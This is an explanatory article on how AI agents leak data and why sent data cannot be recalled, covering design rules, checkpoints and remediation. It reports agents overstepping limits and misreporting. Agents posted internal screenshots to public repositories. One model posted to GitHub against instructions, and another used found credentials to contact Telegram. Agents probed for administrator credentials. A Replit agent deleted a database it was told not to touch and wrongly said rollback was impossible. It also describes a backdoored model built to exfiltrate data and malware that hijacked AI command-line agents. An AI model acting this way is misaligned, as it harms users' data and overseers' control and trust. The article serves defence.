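The experiments ran in a sandbox with invented user data. They show that the attack is feasible, but not that anyone has used it. It requires a user to install a stranger's model and give it both personal data and open access to the web. Like prompt injection that steals data, this is exfiltration, but it involves no confused deputy, because the attacker built the model to serve his purpose and doesn't have to trick it into doing so.

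### The agent's own initiative

In the Cyberhaven test, the assignment included a public report. In other cases, the agent set up the public channel itself, though nobody had asked for anything public.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) covers the largest known example, which researchers at Glow Labs named PixelLeak. Glow sells security software. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that a visual fix worked, and reviewers needed to see screenshots. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, a person can attach images to a proposed change in the browser. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* explains that agents work from the command line, which has no such function for private repositories. So some agents put the images in a public repository and linked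 to them from the private one.

Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 repositories. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* reports 343 affected organisations. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included billing records for a utility company. In 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's own account, which a company's security team does not normally monitor.

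Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent said it had to keep extra files out of the project and that GitHub couldn't show reviewers an image from a private repository, "so I created a new public repo". Both requirements were real, and the public repo met them. The researchers think the agents didn't consider the security implications.

Some of the PixelLeak uploads began with developers rather than agents. In about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, a tool for publishing screenshots, although at several large companies the agent found the tool. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Lasting memory spread the mistake there, though it might have kept NordLayer's agent from reading the passwords a tenth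 time.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a clearer breach in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, in which a model designed for long tasks posted to public GitHub against its instructions. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, describes something similar in an apparently unverified forum post, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. The user says the agent read a file of credentials, used the tokens to contact the messaging service Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats.

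NIST, the American standards agency, defines exfiltration as the unauthorized transfer of information from an information system. This covers both the GitHub posting and PixelLeak, since the definition doesn't require that anybody wanted the data. Under the narrower definition used here, both are leaks, because the agents deliberately sent the data to finish a task and no outsider arranged it.

The narrower definition is more useful because the two situations call for different responses. Someone who exfiltrates data has a use for it and will look for another route if a company closes the first. With PixelLeak there may have been no outside reader, and the agents made no effort to hide what they did, so a monitor that looks for disguised traffic could miss them. An outsider may still take an interest later. Images that gitshot publishes carry a common tag, so a thief who knows the tag can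 collect them.

An agent can also seek data on its own initiative. In a stress test by the start-up Trajectory Labs, agents running Gemini 4 Argon sent the research organisation Epoch AI more than 36,000 requests in three hours, according to 商傳媒. They were looking for the answer to a mathematical problem that didn't exist, and they probed for administrators' credentials. If they had obtained data from Epoch's systems this way, it would have been exfiltration, even though no person had asked for it.

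### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent with all three may be able to make it send the private data out. Willison advises avoiding the combination, because no known filter catches every injected instruction.

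Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: it can process untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent's actions require a person's approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's, since deleting a file counts even if nothing leaves the machine.

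Both ideas are meant for prompt injection, and they describe it well. The other causes of a leak need less:

| Cause of the leak | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless disclosure | needed | not needed | needed |
| Injected instructions | needed | needed | needed |
| Tampered model | needed | not needed at run time | needed |
| The agent's own initiative | needed | not needed | needed |

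Cyberhaven's agents worked from their own company's documents, and the PixelLeak agents from their employers' code. Meta's Rule of Two would have allowed this work, because it lets an agent with private data and a way to send it run unsupervised as long as the agent reads nothing untrustworthy. The rule would catch Back-Reveal only if the user counted the model itself as untrustworthy input, and a user who suspected the model would presumably not have installed it. Meta itself lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve, so a company that treats the rule as a general test for leaks will approve agents that leak without any attacker.

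The agents in the wiki incident read untrusted pages and could change other people's sites, but they probably held little private data, so they had only two of the three properties. Meta's diagram had labelled this combination "safe" until Willison objected in 2025 that an agent can do harm by changing things even when it has no secrets. Meta then relabelled it "lower risk".

The table also shows that it matters which property a company removes, even though two remain in each case. Keeping untrusted content away from an agent stops injected instructions but does nothing about the other three causes. Removing either the private data or the way to send it works against all four. But many jobs, including the report in Cyberhaven's test, need both, so the company has to rely on supervision. That supervision can't depend on the agent asking for it. In 54 of Cyberhaven's runs, the agent had published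 the material before the user answered, and nothing in the set-up made it wait.

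## Why sent data cannot be recalled

Suppose a user in Cyberhaven's test told the agent to take down a report it had published. The agent could delete the page, but anyone who had already opened it could have kept a copy without the agent or the user knowing. For this reason, many designers of agent software classify sending data as irreversible.

### What "irreversible" means

An action is irreversible if nothing the actor can do afterwards is sure to restore the earlier state, so irreversibility depends on who the actor is. If an agent deletes a file from its company's cloud storage, the agent may have no way to undo the deletion, even though the storage administrator can restore the file from a backup. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, similarly defines a side effect as irreversible if that software cannot restore the prior state on its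 own. Sending an email and posting to a public channel both meet this definition.

The definition also requires that the reversal be certain. A stranger who gets a misdirected file may well delete it if the sender asks, but sending it was still irreversible, because the sender could neither make him delete it nor check that he had.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, the actor must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent that saves a private file before editing it can meet all three. When an agent posts the file to an outside server, the copy on its own disk doesn't change, so there is nothing to write back. But the earlier state also includes who has the data, and restoring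 a backup can't take the contents back from an outsider.

Irreversible actions are often harmless. When an agent fetches a public page, the server can log the visit, and the agent can't erase the entry, but usually nobody minds. Some harmful actions can also be reversed. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* how an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database after the customer had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but the customer tried one anyway and got his data back.

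In a second case from the same post, Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder and didn't notice that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder. This destroyed the files, and the agent couldn't recover them. Both agents were wrong about the state of the machine, so an agent's view of whether an action is reversible is weak evidence.

### The argument

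The case for calling an outbound request irreversible rests on four premises:

1. The recipient holds a copy that the sender does not control.
2. Further copies are exact, cost almost nothing and are invisible to the sender.
3. The recipient of ordinary data cannot prove from a distance that it has deleted the data.
4. HTTP has no operation that recalls a request.

If all four hold, the sender can't remove the recipient's copies or find out whether any remain, so the sender has no sure way to undo the disclosure. This doesn't mean the recipient will keep the data or misuse it.

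Sending a file over HTTP copies it to the server, whose operator then decides what happens to the copy. Others, such as proxies and DNS servers along the way, may also hold copies.

This premise fails when one organisation runs both ends. If the developer's agent uploads a test report to the company's own results server, an administrator can delete it there and in the backups, and can check the access log to see who opened it. The premise also fails if the data never arrived, for example because the TLS handshake failed and curl stopped before sending any of the request. But if the connection breaks after curl has sent the body and before the response comes back, the sender may not know whether the server received all of the data or only part of it, so a careful sender has to assume it received everything.

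Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, contrast digital data with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without having had the key can no longer read what is inside, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy that he can read if he gets the key later.

The sender sees only the server's response to the request, not what happens to the data afterwards. A canary token, which is a fake credential or unique link that triggers an alert when somebody uses it, can reveal some later use. But somebody may have copied the data even if no alert arrives. Copies are likely even without bad intent because they are cheap to store. Many servers back up their data every night, so an honest recipient may not know where all its copies are. This is less true of enormous data sets, which are expensive to store twice, but passwords and documents are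 small.

A server can't prove with a certificate that it has deleted the sender's data. Suppose the sender asks for a certificate that only someone holding the data could compute. An honest server computes the certificate, sends it and deletes the data. A dishonest server copies the data first and then does the same, so the sender receives identical certificates and can't tell the two servers apart. A more elaborate certificate doesn't help, because the dishonest server can follow any procedure that the honest one can.

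The premise concerns only remote proof that data has been deleted. A company can send an auditor or hold the recipient to a contract, and either may give it good reason to believe the data is gone. But an auditor can inspect only the machines they know about.

The IETF's HTTP standard defines eight methods: GET, HEAD, POST, PUT, DELETE, CONNECT, OPTIONS and TRACE. None of them recalls an earlier request. The closest is DELETE, which Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) explain in *DELETE*, a section of that standard, asks the server to remove the link between an address and what the address currently leads to. The server might or might not destroy the stored data. An older version of the standard, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.7 DELETE*, states that the client has no guarantee that the server carried out the deletion, even if the server reports success, and that a server may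 report success when it only intends to move the data somewhere inaccessible.

A DELETE request also needs the address of the data to be deleted. A search query recorded in a server's log normally has no address, and an agent that posts to a Slack webhook gets back only "ok", without an address for the message.

Closing the connection stops only data that has not yet arrived. If an agent uploads a 10-megabyte file at one megabyte per second and somebody stops it after four seconds, the server already has about four megabytes. The operating system may still deliver a little more data that curl had already handed to it. The chat message about the test results is a few hundred bytes long and normally fits in a single packet, so it cannot be stopped partway.

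The lack of a recall method is the least important of the four premises. Even if HTTP had one, the recipient's server would have to carry out the recall, and an operator who wanted to keep the data could set the server to ignore it.

### Output commit

Engineers of distributed systems, in which programs on different machines work together by exchanging messages, met this problem decades before AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how such systems recover from a crash. Each program regularly saves a checkpoint, a record of its state, to storage that survives failures. After a crash, the program restarts from a checkpoint and loses only part of its work.

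Messages make rollback harder. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before the message. B now has a message that, in A's restored state, was never sent. The system can remove this contradiction by rolling B back to a point before the message arrived. That may force a third program to roll back, and in bad cases the whole computation returns to its start. So a system that controls the receiver can undo the receipt of a message, but doing so discards the receiver's later work.

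The system has no such control over the outside world. In their survey, Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. They model the outside world as a special process that cannot roll back or take part in recovery. Before sending anything to it, the system must make sure that it could recover the state from which the message was sent, whatever fails later. They call this the output commit problem and credit it to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* (Google Patents), a patent on the same approach, states more exactly that a message may leave the system once storage holds a log of every message that causally led to it.

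The rule delays output until the logs are safe. The idea only partly carries over to agents. A cash machine that follows the rule is sure to have a record of paying out 100 dollars, but the rule doesn't ensure that the customer was entitled to the money. To prevent leaks, the system would have to hold output until someone or something had approved it, which is usually much harder than making the logs safe.

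### An agent restored one minute after posting a file

Many agent products now offer checkpoints, and some can capture an entire machine, including its memory and running programs. Suppose such a system takes a snapshot at 10:00. At 10:04 the agent uploads a test report containing a database password to the wrong server. The developer notices at 10:05 and restores the snapshot.

| | 10:00 | 10:05, before restoring | 10:05, after restoring |
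|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's record of the upload | none | present | none |
| Report on the outside server | none | present | present |

The restored machine is exactly as it was at 10:00, but the world outside it is as it was at 10:05. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this as a pair of states, S inside the snapshot and W in the outside world. In simplified notation, the agent resumes from (S₁₀:₀₀, W₁₀:₀₅), a pair that never occurred in the original run.

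Wu and colleagues describe two ways that restoring an agent from a snapshot can go wrong. In an "orphaned effect", the agent loses the information it needs to deal with an action it has taken. After an upload, for example, the restored agent no longer has the server's response, which may have included the file's address. To request the file's deletion, a developer will need a log kept outside the snapshot. In an "effect replay", the agent repeats the action because its own record shows that it hasn't done it yet. If a planted instruction caused the upload, the agent may well read that instruction again and send a second copy.

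In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected any second transfer with the same reference number. After each restore, the agent repeated the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank accepted it. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Older recovery methods avoid the problem by replaying a program exactly as it ran before, but a language model often produces slightly different text from the same starting point.

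Ten trials with one model are a small sample, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. Users of CrewAI, for example, reported that agents had re-sent emails. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it.

Changing the order of acting and saving does not fix this. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 cases, typically by repeating the action. When it saved first, recovery failed in 93, because the restored agent had a record of an action that had never happened. These rates apply to failures at the worst possible moment. In the researchers' broader test of 1,735 runs, records of outside effects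 were lost in only 40, mainly because few of the tasks sent anything outside.

If an agent makes the same payment twice, the loss is the second payment, which the bank can often refund, but a leak does most of its damage the first time the data is sent. Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not yet built, a separate log of irreversible calls that would give a restored agent the recorded response instead of letting it act twice. In the example, the log would prevent a second upload and preserve the record of the first, but the report would still be on the server.

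### Undo send and message recall

The "undo send" button in many email services cancels a message that has not left yet. The service holds each message for a short time, usually seconds, before sending it, much like the wait in output commit. This delay helps a person who spots a mistake at once, but it would help with an agent's leak only if a person or program examined the message before it was sent.

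Some office mail systems can also recall a message after delivery, if one organisation, or one provider acting for it, runs both mailboxes and can remove the message from the recipient's inbox. Rolling back program B in a distributed system is possible for the same reason. If the message has gone to another company's mail server, the sender can only request its removal.

Even inside one organisation, recalling a message does not erase what people have learned from it. If an agent posts salary figures in its company's chat, an administrator can delete the post, but colleagues who have read it still know the figures.

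### Compensating actions

In the 1980s, database researchers developed another approach for long jobs that a system can't run as one indivisible step. They split such a job, which they called a saga, into smaller transactions and paired each with a compensating transaction. If one step reserves an airline seat and a later step fails, the compensating transaction cancels the reservation. Cancelling undoes the step for practical purposes, but it may not return the database to exactly its earlier state.

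The state after compensation can differ only slightly from the original. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a database table, then removed it. In one configuration, an empty internal table stayed behind. Few people would care about that, so compensation was adequate.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* defines dependent transactions as those that have read data written by the transaction being undone. Compensation deliberately leaves their effects in place. A recipient who has read a leaked file is in the same position as a dependent transaction, so even perfect compensation would leave him with what he has read, which is what matters in a leak. arc42's *saga pattern* warns that nobody can retract an email or a payout made too early, and advises sending them only at or after the point where the job will no longer be rolled back.

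Researchers who classify agents' actions disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count it as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs, also counts a mistaken notification as compensable if a cancellation can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi count the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message.

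Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working, and ask whether the outcome can still meet the user's new wishes. A correction can usually achieve this when an email gives the wrong meeting time, but it can't help when an email contains a password, because the harm is that someone has read it. Zhai and colleagues accept this limit, noting that a better planner "cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered".

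An agent's software should therefore avoid offering a general "undo" for all of the agent's actions. In *Task-State Governance*, the rollback window shows which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for. A user who sees this at least knows that a rollback would not recall uploaded data.

### Destroying the key

If the sender encrypts a file before sending it and later destroys every copy of the key, all copies of the encrypted file become unreadable at once, including those the sender doesn't know about. This works when only the sender holds the key. For example, a company can store encrypted backups on another firm's servers and destroy the key when it wants the backups gone. The files stay unreadable only as long as nobody breaks the encryption.

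Destroying the encryption key makes a stored file unreadable because the storage firm never had the key. A recipient who could read the file had either the key or the decrypted contents, and could have kept a copy. The encryption in HTTPS doesn't prevent this, since the server decrypts the data on arrival. So when an agent posts a readable file, the sender has no key it can destroy to make the recipient's copy unreadable. If the file contains a password, the company can still cancel the password, which makes the copy useless for logging in but does not retrieve it.

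### Certified deletion

Broadbent and Islam show that a recipient can prove deletion if the data is in quantum form. Unlike ordinary bits, quantum states cannot in general be copied.

Their sender hides a message with the help of qubits, quantum systems that here carry one bit each. The sender prepares each qubit in one of two ways, called bases, chosen at random and kept secret. A measurement in the matching basis gives the correct bit. A measurement in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit. The bits in the first basis help to hide the message, and the bits in the second serve as a check. The hidden message is

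x′ = msg ⊕ H(r₁) ⊕ u

where r₁ stands for the bits in the first basis, H is a function that condenses them, u is a further random string, and ⊕ is an operation that masks one string of bits with another. Anyone who knows both masks can remove them.

To delete the message, the recipient measures all the qubits in the second basis and sends back the results as ordinary bits. The sender compares the results at the check positions with the bits she recorded. If they match, the recipient must have measured in the second basis, which destroyed the bits in r₁ he would need to read the message.

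A dishonest recipient could instead measure everything in the first basis and keep r₁. He would then have to guess the check bits, and with 100 of them he would get them all right with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The actual scheme allows for some errors from imperfect equipment. To rule out cleverer strategies, Broadbent and Islam use a form of the uncertainty principle:

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

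The first term measures how hard it is to guess the bits in the first basis, given everything the recipient has kept. The second measures how much information about the check bits is still missing, given the recipient's certificate. The number of qubits is n. The full version adds a small allowance for failure. A good certificate makes the second term small, so the first must be large.

The scheme prevents exact copying and lets the recipient prove deletion from a distance, so those two obstacles to recall are specific to ordinary data. But it can't recall a message the recipient could already read. The recipient must delete the data before he gets the key. If he had both, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a convincing deletion certificate. Someone who receives a leaked, readable file is in the same position.

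*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for a recipient, and suggests using it for data stored on a quantum cloud server. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes a stronger guarantee from other researchers, under which the message stays hidden after deletion even from someone with unlimited computing power. None of these methods applies to a curl command, because the body of an HTTP request consists of ordinary bits.

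### When the label is too broad

Under the strict definition, almost every request to someone else's server is irreversible, because it reveals at least that someone asked for something. The definition therefore gives little help in deciding which requests deserve attention.

Sending data to a recipient who is entitled to it may be irreversible, but it isn't a leak. For example, a company can't take back the accounts it sends to its auditor, but it has no reason to want to. If the data is already public, the request gives the recipient almost nothing new. An agent that posts a paragraph from a published manual reveals only that it was working with that manual, though that could sometimes be sensitive.

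Waghmare and Sufi ran into this difficulty when they tried to label real tools. They drafted ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible", and rated 115 of them (21.5%) irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. He rated 65 tools in the sample irreversible, while the draft had rated 34 that way. One reason is that a reviewer who counts every possible outside observer will rate many more actions irreversible. One reviewer with AI suggestions can't show which ratings are right, but the gap suggests that the definition alone doesn't determine which tools count as irreversible.

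The label can also be too narrow. When an action sends notifications as a side effect, Waghmare and Sufi rate it by whether the main change is recoverable. Suppose an agent adds a customer's name to a ticket, and an outgoing webhook sends every edit to another company. The agent can restore the ticket's old text, so the edit looks reversible, but the other company still has the name.

Zhai and colleagues use the simplest rule, that fetching a page doesn't change the world. This is adequate for their purpose but misses data sent out in the address. Waghmare and Sufi's software also normally treats a fetch as having no effect, but once the agent has read data in a session, it treats any request that could carry data out as irreversible unless all the request's destinations are on an allowlist.

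In recordings of 29 earlier agent runs where an attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified, this rule would have stopped every such action for approval. A simpler rule that required approval only for actions that write or change something would have stopped 18. Catching the other 11 depended on treating web fetches as a possible way for data to leave. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler one. An earlier version that classed every web visit as irreversible also caught all 29 actions, with 1,911 requests. Both versions added very few requests, but the recordings came from benchmark tasks with a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A coding agent that reads private files and looks up documentation all day would probably trigger the rule far more often.

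## What can be done after data has been sent

A company that discovers a leak can't recall the data, because it doesn't control the copies, but it can limit the harm. It can revoke leaked credentials so that they no longer work. It can also ask the recipient to delete the data, ask a website to take down a public copy, or notify the people affected.

| Response | What it changes | What it leaves as it was |
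|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The credential stops working | The recipient's copy, and anything he already took with it |
| Deletion request | A willing recipient deletes the copies he can find | Copies he overlooked, kept or passed on |
| Takedown | New visitors can't get the data from that address | Copies that earlier visitors made |
| Notification | The people affected can protect themselves | Every copy |

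### Revoking a credential

A server accepts a key because it matches the server's records. When the owner revokes the key, those records change and the server refuses it from then on. Revoking a key doesn't require a thief's cooperation or even knowing who the thief is, so it is much more dependable than a deletion request.

Cancelling a key immediately also breaks every program that uses it. To avoid an outage, the owner often rotates the key, which means creating a new one, giving it to each program, and then cancelling the old one. A thief can keep using the old key until the owner cancels it.

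Revoking a stolen key doesn't undo what the thief did before then. The thief may have copied a database or created another account that still works after the key is revoked. The owner has to search the logs for new users and keys, and the logs may be incomplete. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes organisations whose stolen keys let strangers use AI models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. None had turned on full logging, and the default logs leave out prompts and answers, so the owners couldn't see what the strangers had used the models for.

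### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a leaked credential works for someone who shouldn't have it:

exposure window = time to notice + time to revoke

At 10:04, an agent uploads the test report, which contains a database password, to the wrong server. The developer notices at 10:05, so the time to notice is one minute. He creates a new password, updates the three programs that need it, and cancels the old password at 10:50. The time to revoke is therefore 45 minutes, and the exposure window is 46 minutes. If he cancelled the old password first and let the three programs fail temporarily, the window might be only three minutes. But if nobody noticed the upload for 30 days, the window would be 30 days and 45 minutes, and quicker revocation would hardly shorten it.

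Thieves can act faster than any of these measures. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that took 53 fake AWS keys from decoy servers over six days. Whoever ran them tried to use the keys on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft, too quickly for a person to notice and revoke the key.

Revoking a leaked key late is still worthwhile, because much of the misuse can come later. On 25 June 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately published a working AWS key in a file on GitHub. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, AWS detected the key and warned Permiso the same day, and strangers began trying it within minutes. The heaviest use came about 40 days after the leak, when the account handled more than 75,000 prompts in two days, mostly for a sexual role-play service. Cancelling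 the key after a week would have been too late to stop the first attempts, but it would have prevented nearly all of this use.

AWS placed a restriction on the key on 1 August, 37 days after its warning. The prompts still went through, so the restriction either came too late or didn't cover the AI service. Permiso had left the key working on purpose, and AWS pointed out that the test deliberately ignored good security practice, so the 37 days are weak evidence of how slowly ordinary owners react. But the test does show that a warning doesn't shorten the time a key can be misused unless someone acts on it.

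### Asking the recipient to delete the data

A deletion request can work if the sender knows who has the data and the recipient is willing to look for copies. A supplier that received a customer list by mistake will usually cooperate because it wants to keep the business. A thief has no such reason to cooperate, and may learn from the request that the data is valuable.

Even a recipient willing to delete data may have reasons to keep it for a while. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would store all customers' prompts and responses for its most capable models for 30 days, to help it detect cyberattacks. If an agent sent one of these models a file of passwords, the owner had to expect Anthropic to keep a copy for a month. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic later developed a system that lets business customers keep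 this data with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. This gives customers control over the stored copy, but the model still has to read the prompt to answer it.

Other companies offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. In effect, the customer makes a deletion request in advance for every prompt, but normally can't check whether the provider honours it.

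### The Dragos experiment

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, found a way to check some of these promises from outside. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services and watched for signs that someone else had read them. He published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

The services included aggregators, which offer developers many models through one address and pass each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. A request may go through several companies on the way. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system it couldn't identify.

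Each prompt contained canary tokens, including a unique web address and a key to a real but empty AWS account. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, the team sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If someone later opened the address or tried the key, Moore could tell which prompt it came from.

The most serious results came from at least three hosting companies that attackers appeared to have broken into. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the earliest intrusion to mid-July and reports that none of the three companies knew about it until Dragos contacted them. In the largest case, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours, and tens of thousands of requests to AWS used the stolen keys. The attackers looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and added their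 own user accounts, which would have kept working after the original keys were cancelled.

Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model, because the provider had rejected them first. Moore concludes that the attackers copied the requests as they entered the provider's systems. Zero retention doesn't protect against this, because it limits what a provider stores after processing a request, and the attackers already had their copy by then.

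The other results didn't require a break-in. Some resellers logged customers' prompts with ordinary software features and, in Moore's judgement, passed them to people who then used the planted credentials. He traced this by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and checking which routes led to an alert.

Moore also found that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. The marking evidently didn't prevent the visits. The higher share doesn't prove that the marking attracted attention, because marked and unmarked prompts may have taken different routes. Prompts sent through American hosts that resold the laboratory's models also led to visits.

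Techno-Science describes a link that somebody in China opened 24 days after the prompt was sent, and that several other devices opened later. It also reports that someone opened links several days after they were sent, despite a zero-retention setting. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* mentions links opened months later, and one that turned up in a Chinese company's internal chat. Moore explains that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The customer has an agreement with the first company, which may send the prompt to others that never made the same promise.

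The experiment can't measure the total amount of copying, because a thief who only stored the prompts, or who recognised the keys as bait, would have triggered no alert. Moore's counts are therefore minimums. An opened link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, since software often opens links automatically. When several companies handled a request, the alert alone doesn't show which one was responsible. The results don't give a general failure rate for AI providers. Because the secrets were fake, the harm to real customers is an inference, but it is a strong one at the breached hosts, because the test prompts travelled alongside customers' requests and the attackers almost certainly copied both.

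Other researchers have found similar behaviour among routers, services that pass requests between an agent and a model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) summarises a study of 428 routers, 400 of them free. Seventeen of the free ones used an AWS key the researchers had planted, and one emptied a small cryptocurrency wallet.

### Taking down a public copy

If an agent has posted data on a public website, the owner can often get it removed within minutes. This stops new visitors from finding it there, which matters when few people have seen it yet. However, search engines and archives may already have copies.

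On GitHub, even removing the data from the original project takes several steps, because the version-control system git keeps every saved version. If an agent commits a file of passwords and then deletes it, anyone can still open the earlier version. In its guide to removing sensitive data, GitHub tells users to revoke any exposed credential first, which may be all they need to do. For other data, they have to rewrite the project's history with a special tool and upload the new version. Every colleague with an old copy must then clean it up or replace it, because merging from an old copy can bring the data back.

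GitHub warns that even after the project is rewritten, the data may remain in clones (copies on other machines), forks (copies under other accounts), proposed changes, and pages that GitHub has cached. Its support staff can clear the cached pages and remove references from proposed changes, but they do this only when revoking credentials wouldn't remove the risk. They can't delete copies from other people's computers.

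A company can take these steps only if it controls the project. In PixelLeak, most of the public repositories belonged to employees' own accounts, so the employer would have to find each employee and ask them to take the steps, or ask GitHub.

### The Nx attack

Taking down leaked credentials achieves little, as an August 2025 attack on users of Nx, a free tool for managing large software projects, showed. Developers downloaded the main Nx package from npm, a public registry, more than 3.5 million times a week, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated workflows to steal a publishing token, then used it to release malicious versions.

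Once a developer had installed one of these versions, the malware searched the machine for credentials. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* explains that the malware used AI command-line agents that the victims had installed themselves. The malware ran with the developer's permissions, so an agent that received its request could not easily tell that the developer hadn't written it.

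The malware then posted what it had found to GitHub, in a new repository under the victim's own account. Aikido, a security company, points out that the attacker chose to publish the data openly instead of sending it to his own servers. So anyone who knew the repositories' naming pattern could collect other people's credentials. Socket counted more than 1,000 victim accounts with such repositories.

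GitHub deleted at least some of the repositories. This reduced further copying but removed the clearest sign that a victim was affected. In their advisory, which Mondoo reproduces, the Nx maintainers told users to check their account's audit log for the creation of such a repository, but warned that GitHub might already have deleted it. To be safe, they told users to replace their GitHub and npm credentials, and anything in their environment variables.

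Not everyone did this in time. The maintainers published the advisory on 27 August. StepSecurity reports that two developers warned of a second wave the next evening. Attackers were using the leaked credentials to make companies' private repositories public and copy them into other compromised accounts. So at least some of the credentials still worked a day after the advisory, whether or not the repositories that had exposed them were still online.

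### Data that cannot be cancelled

The first wave of the Nx attack leaked credentials, which their owners could have cancelled. The second leaked source code, for which there is no similar remedy.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports a similar incident at Together AI, a company that runs models for others. By Together AI's account, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July 2026. Together AI could cancel the credential, and customers could change any passwords in their prompts, but if a prompt contained a business plan, nothing the customer did would make it less useful to whoever had it.

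How much an owner can still do depends on why the data is valuable. A key is valuable only because a server accepts it, so its owner can make it useless by revoking it. Similarly, a bank can issue a new payment card number, but the customer's date of birth in the same file will stay correct for life.

If source code has been sent, the owner can replace any passwords in it and fix weaknesses that a reader might exploit. Copyright also gives the owner a legal claim against someone who sells the code. However, a competitor who has read it may understand how the product works, and rewriting the product won't remove that knowledge.

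Legal protection for a trade secret is easier to lose, because it lasts only while the information stays secret. If an agent sends a formula to one supplier, a court may order the supplier not to use it or pass it on, and the formula can remain protected. But if the agent posts the formula on a public page and competitors learn it, the protection may be permanently lost.

A leaked medical record leaves the fewest options. A hospital can give the patient a new record number but can't change the diagnosis, which may still embarrass the patient decades later. Other secrets lose their value with time, such as sales figures that a company will publish in a week. A takedown or court order can help a lot with these, because even slowing their spread is useful.

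### Notifying the people affected

Telling the people affected matters more when nobody can make the data useless. A patient who knows about a leak can watch for blackmail or fraud. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such warnings in many cases. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure, so an agent can cause one by mistake, without any attacker.

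Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the national data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the controller takes longer, it must give reasons. It need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notification only when the risk is high.

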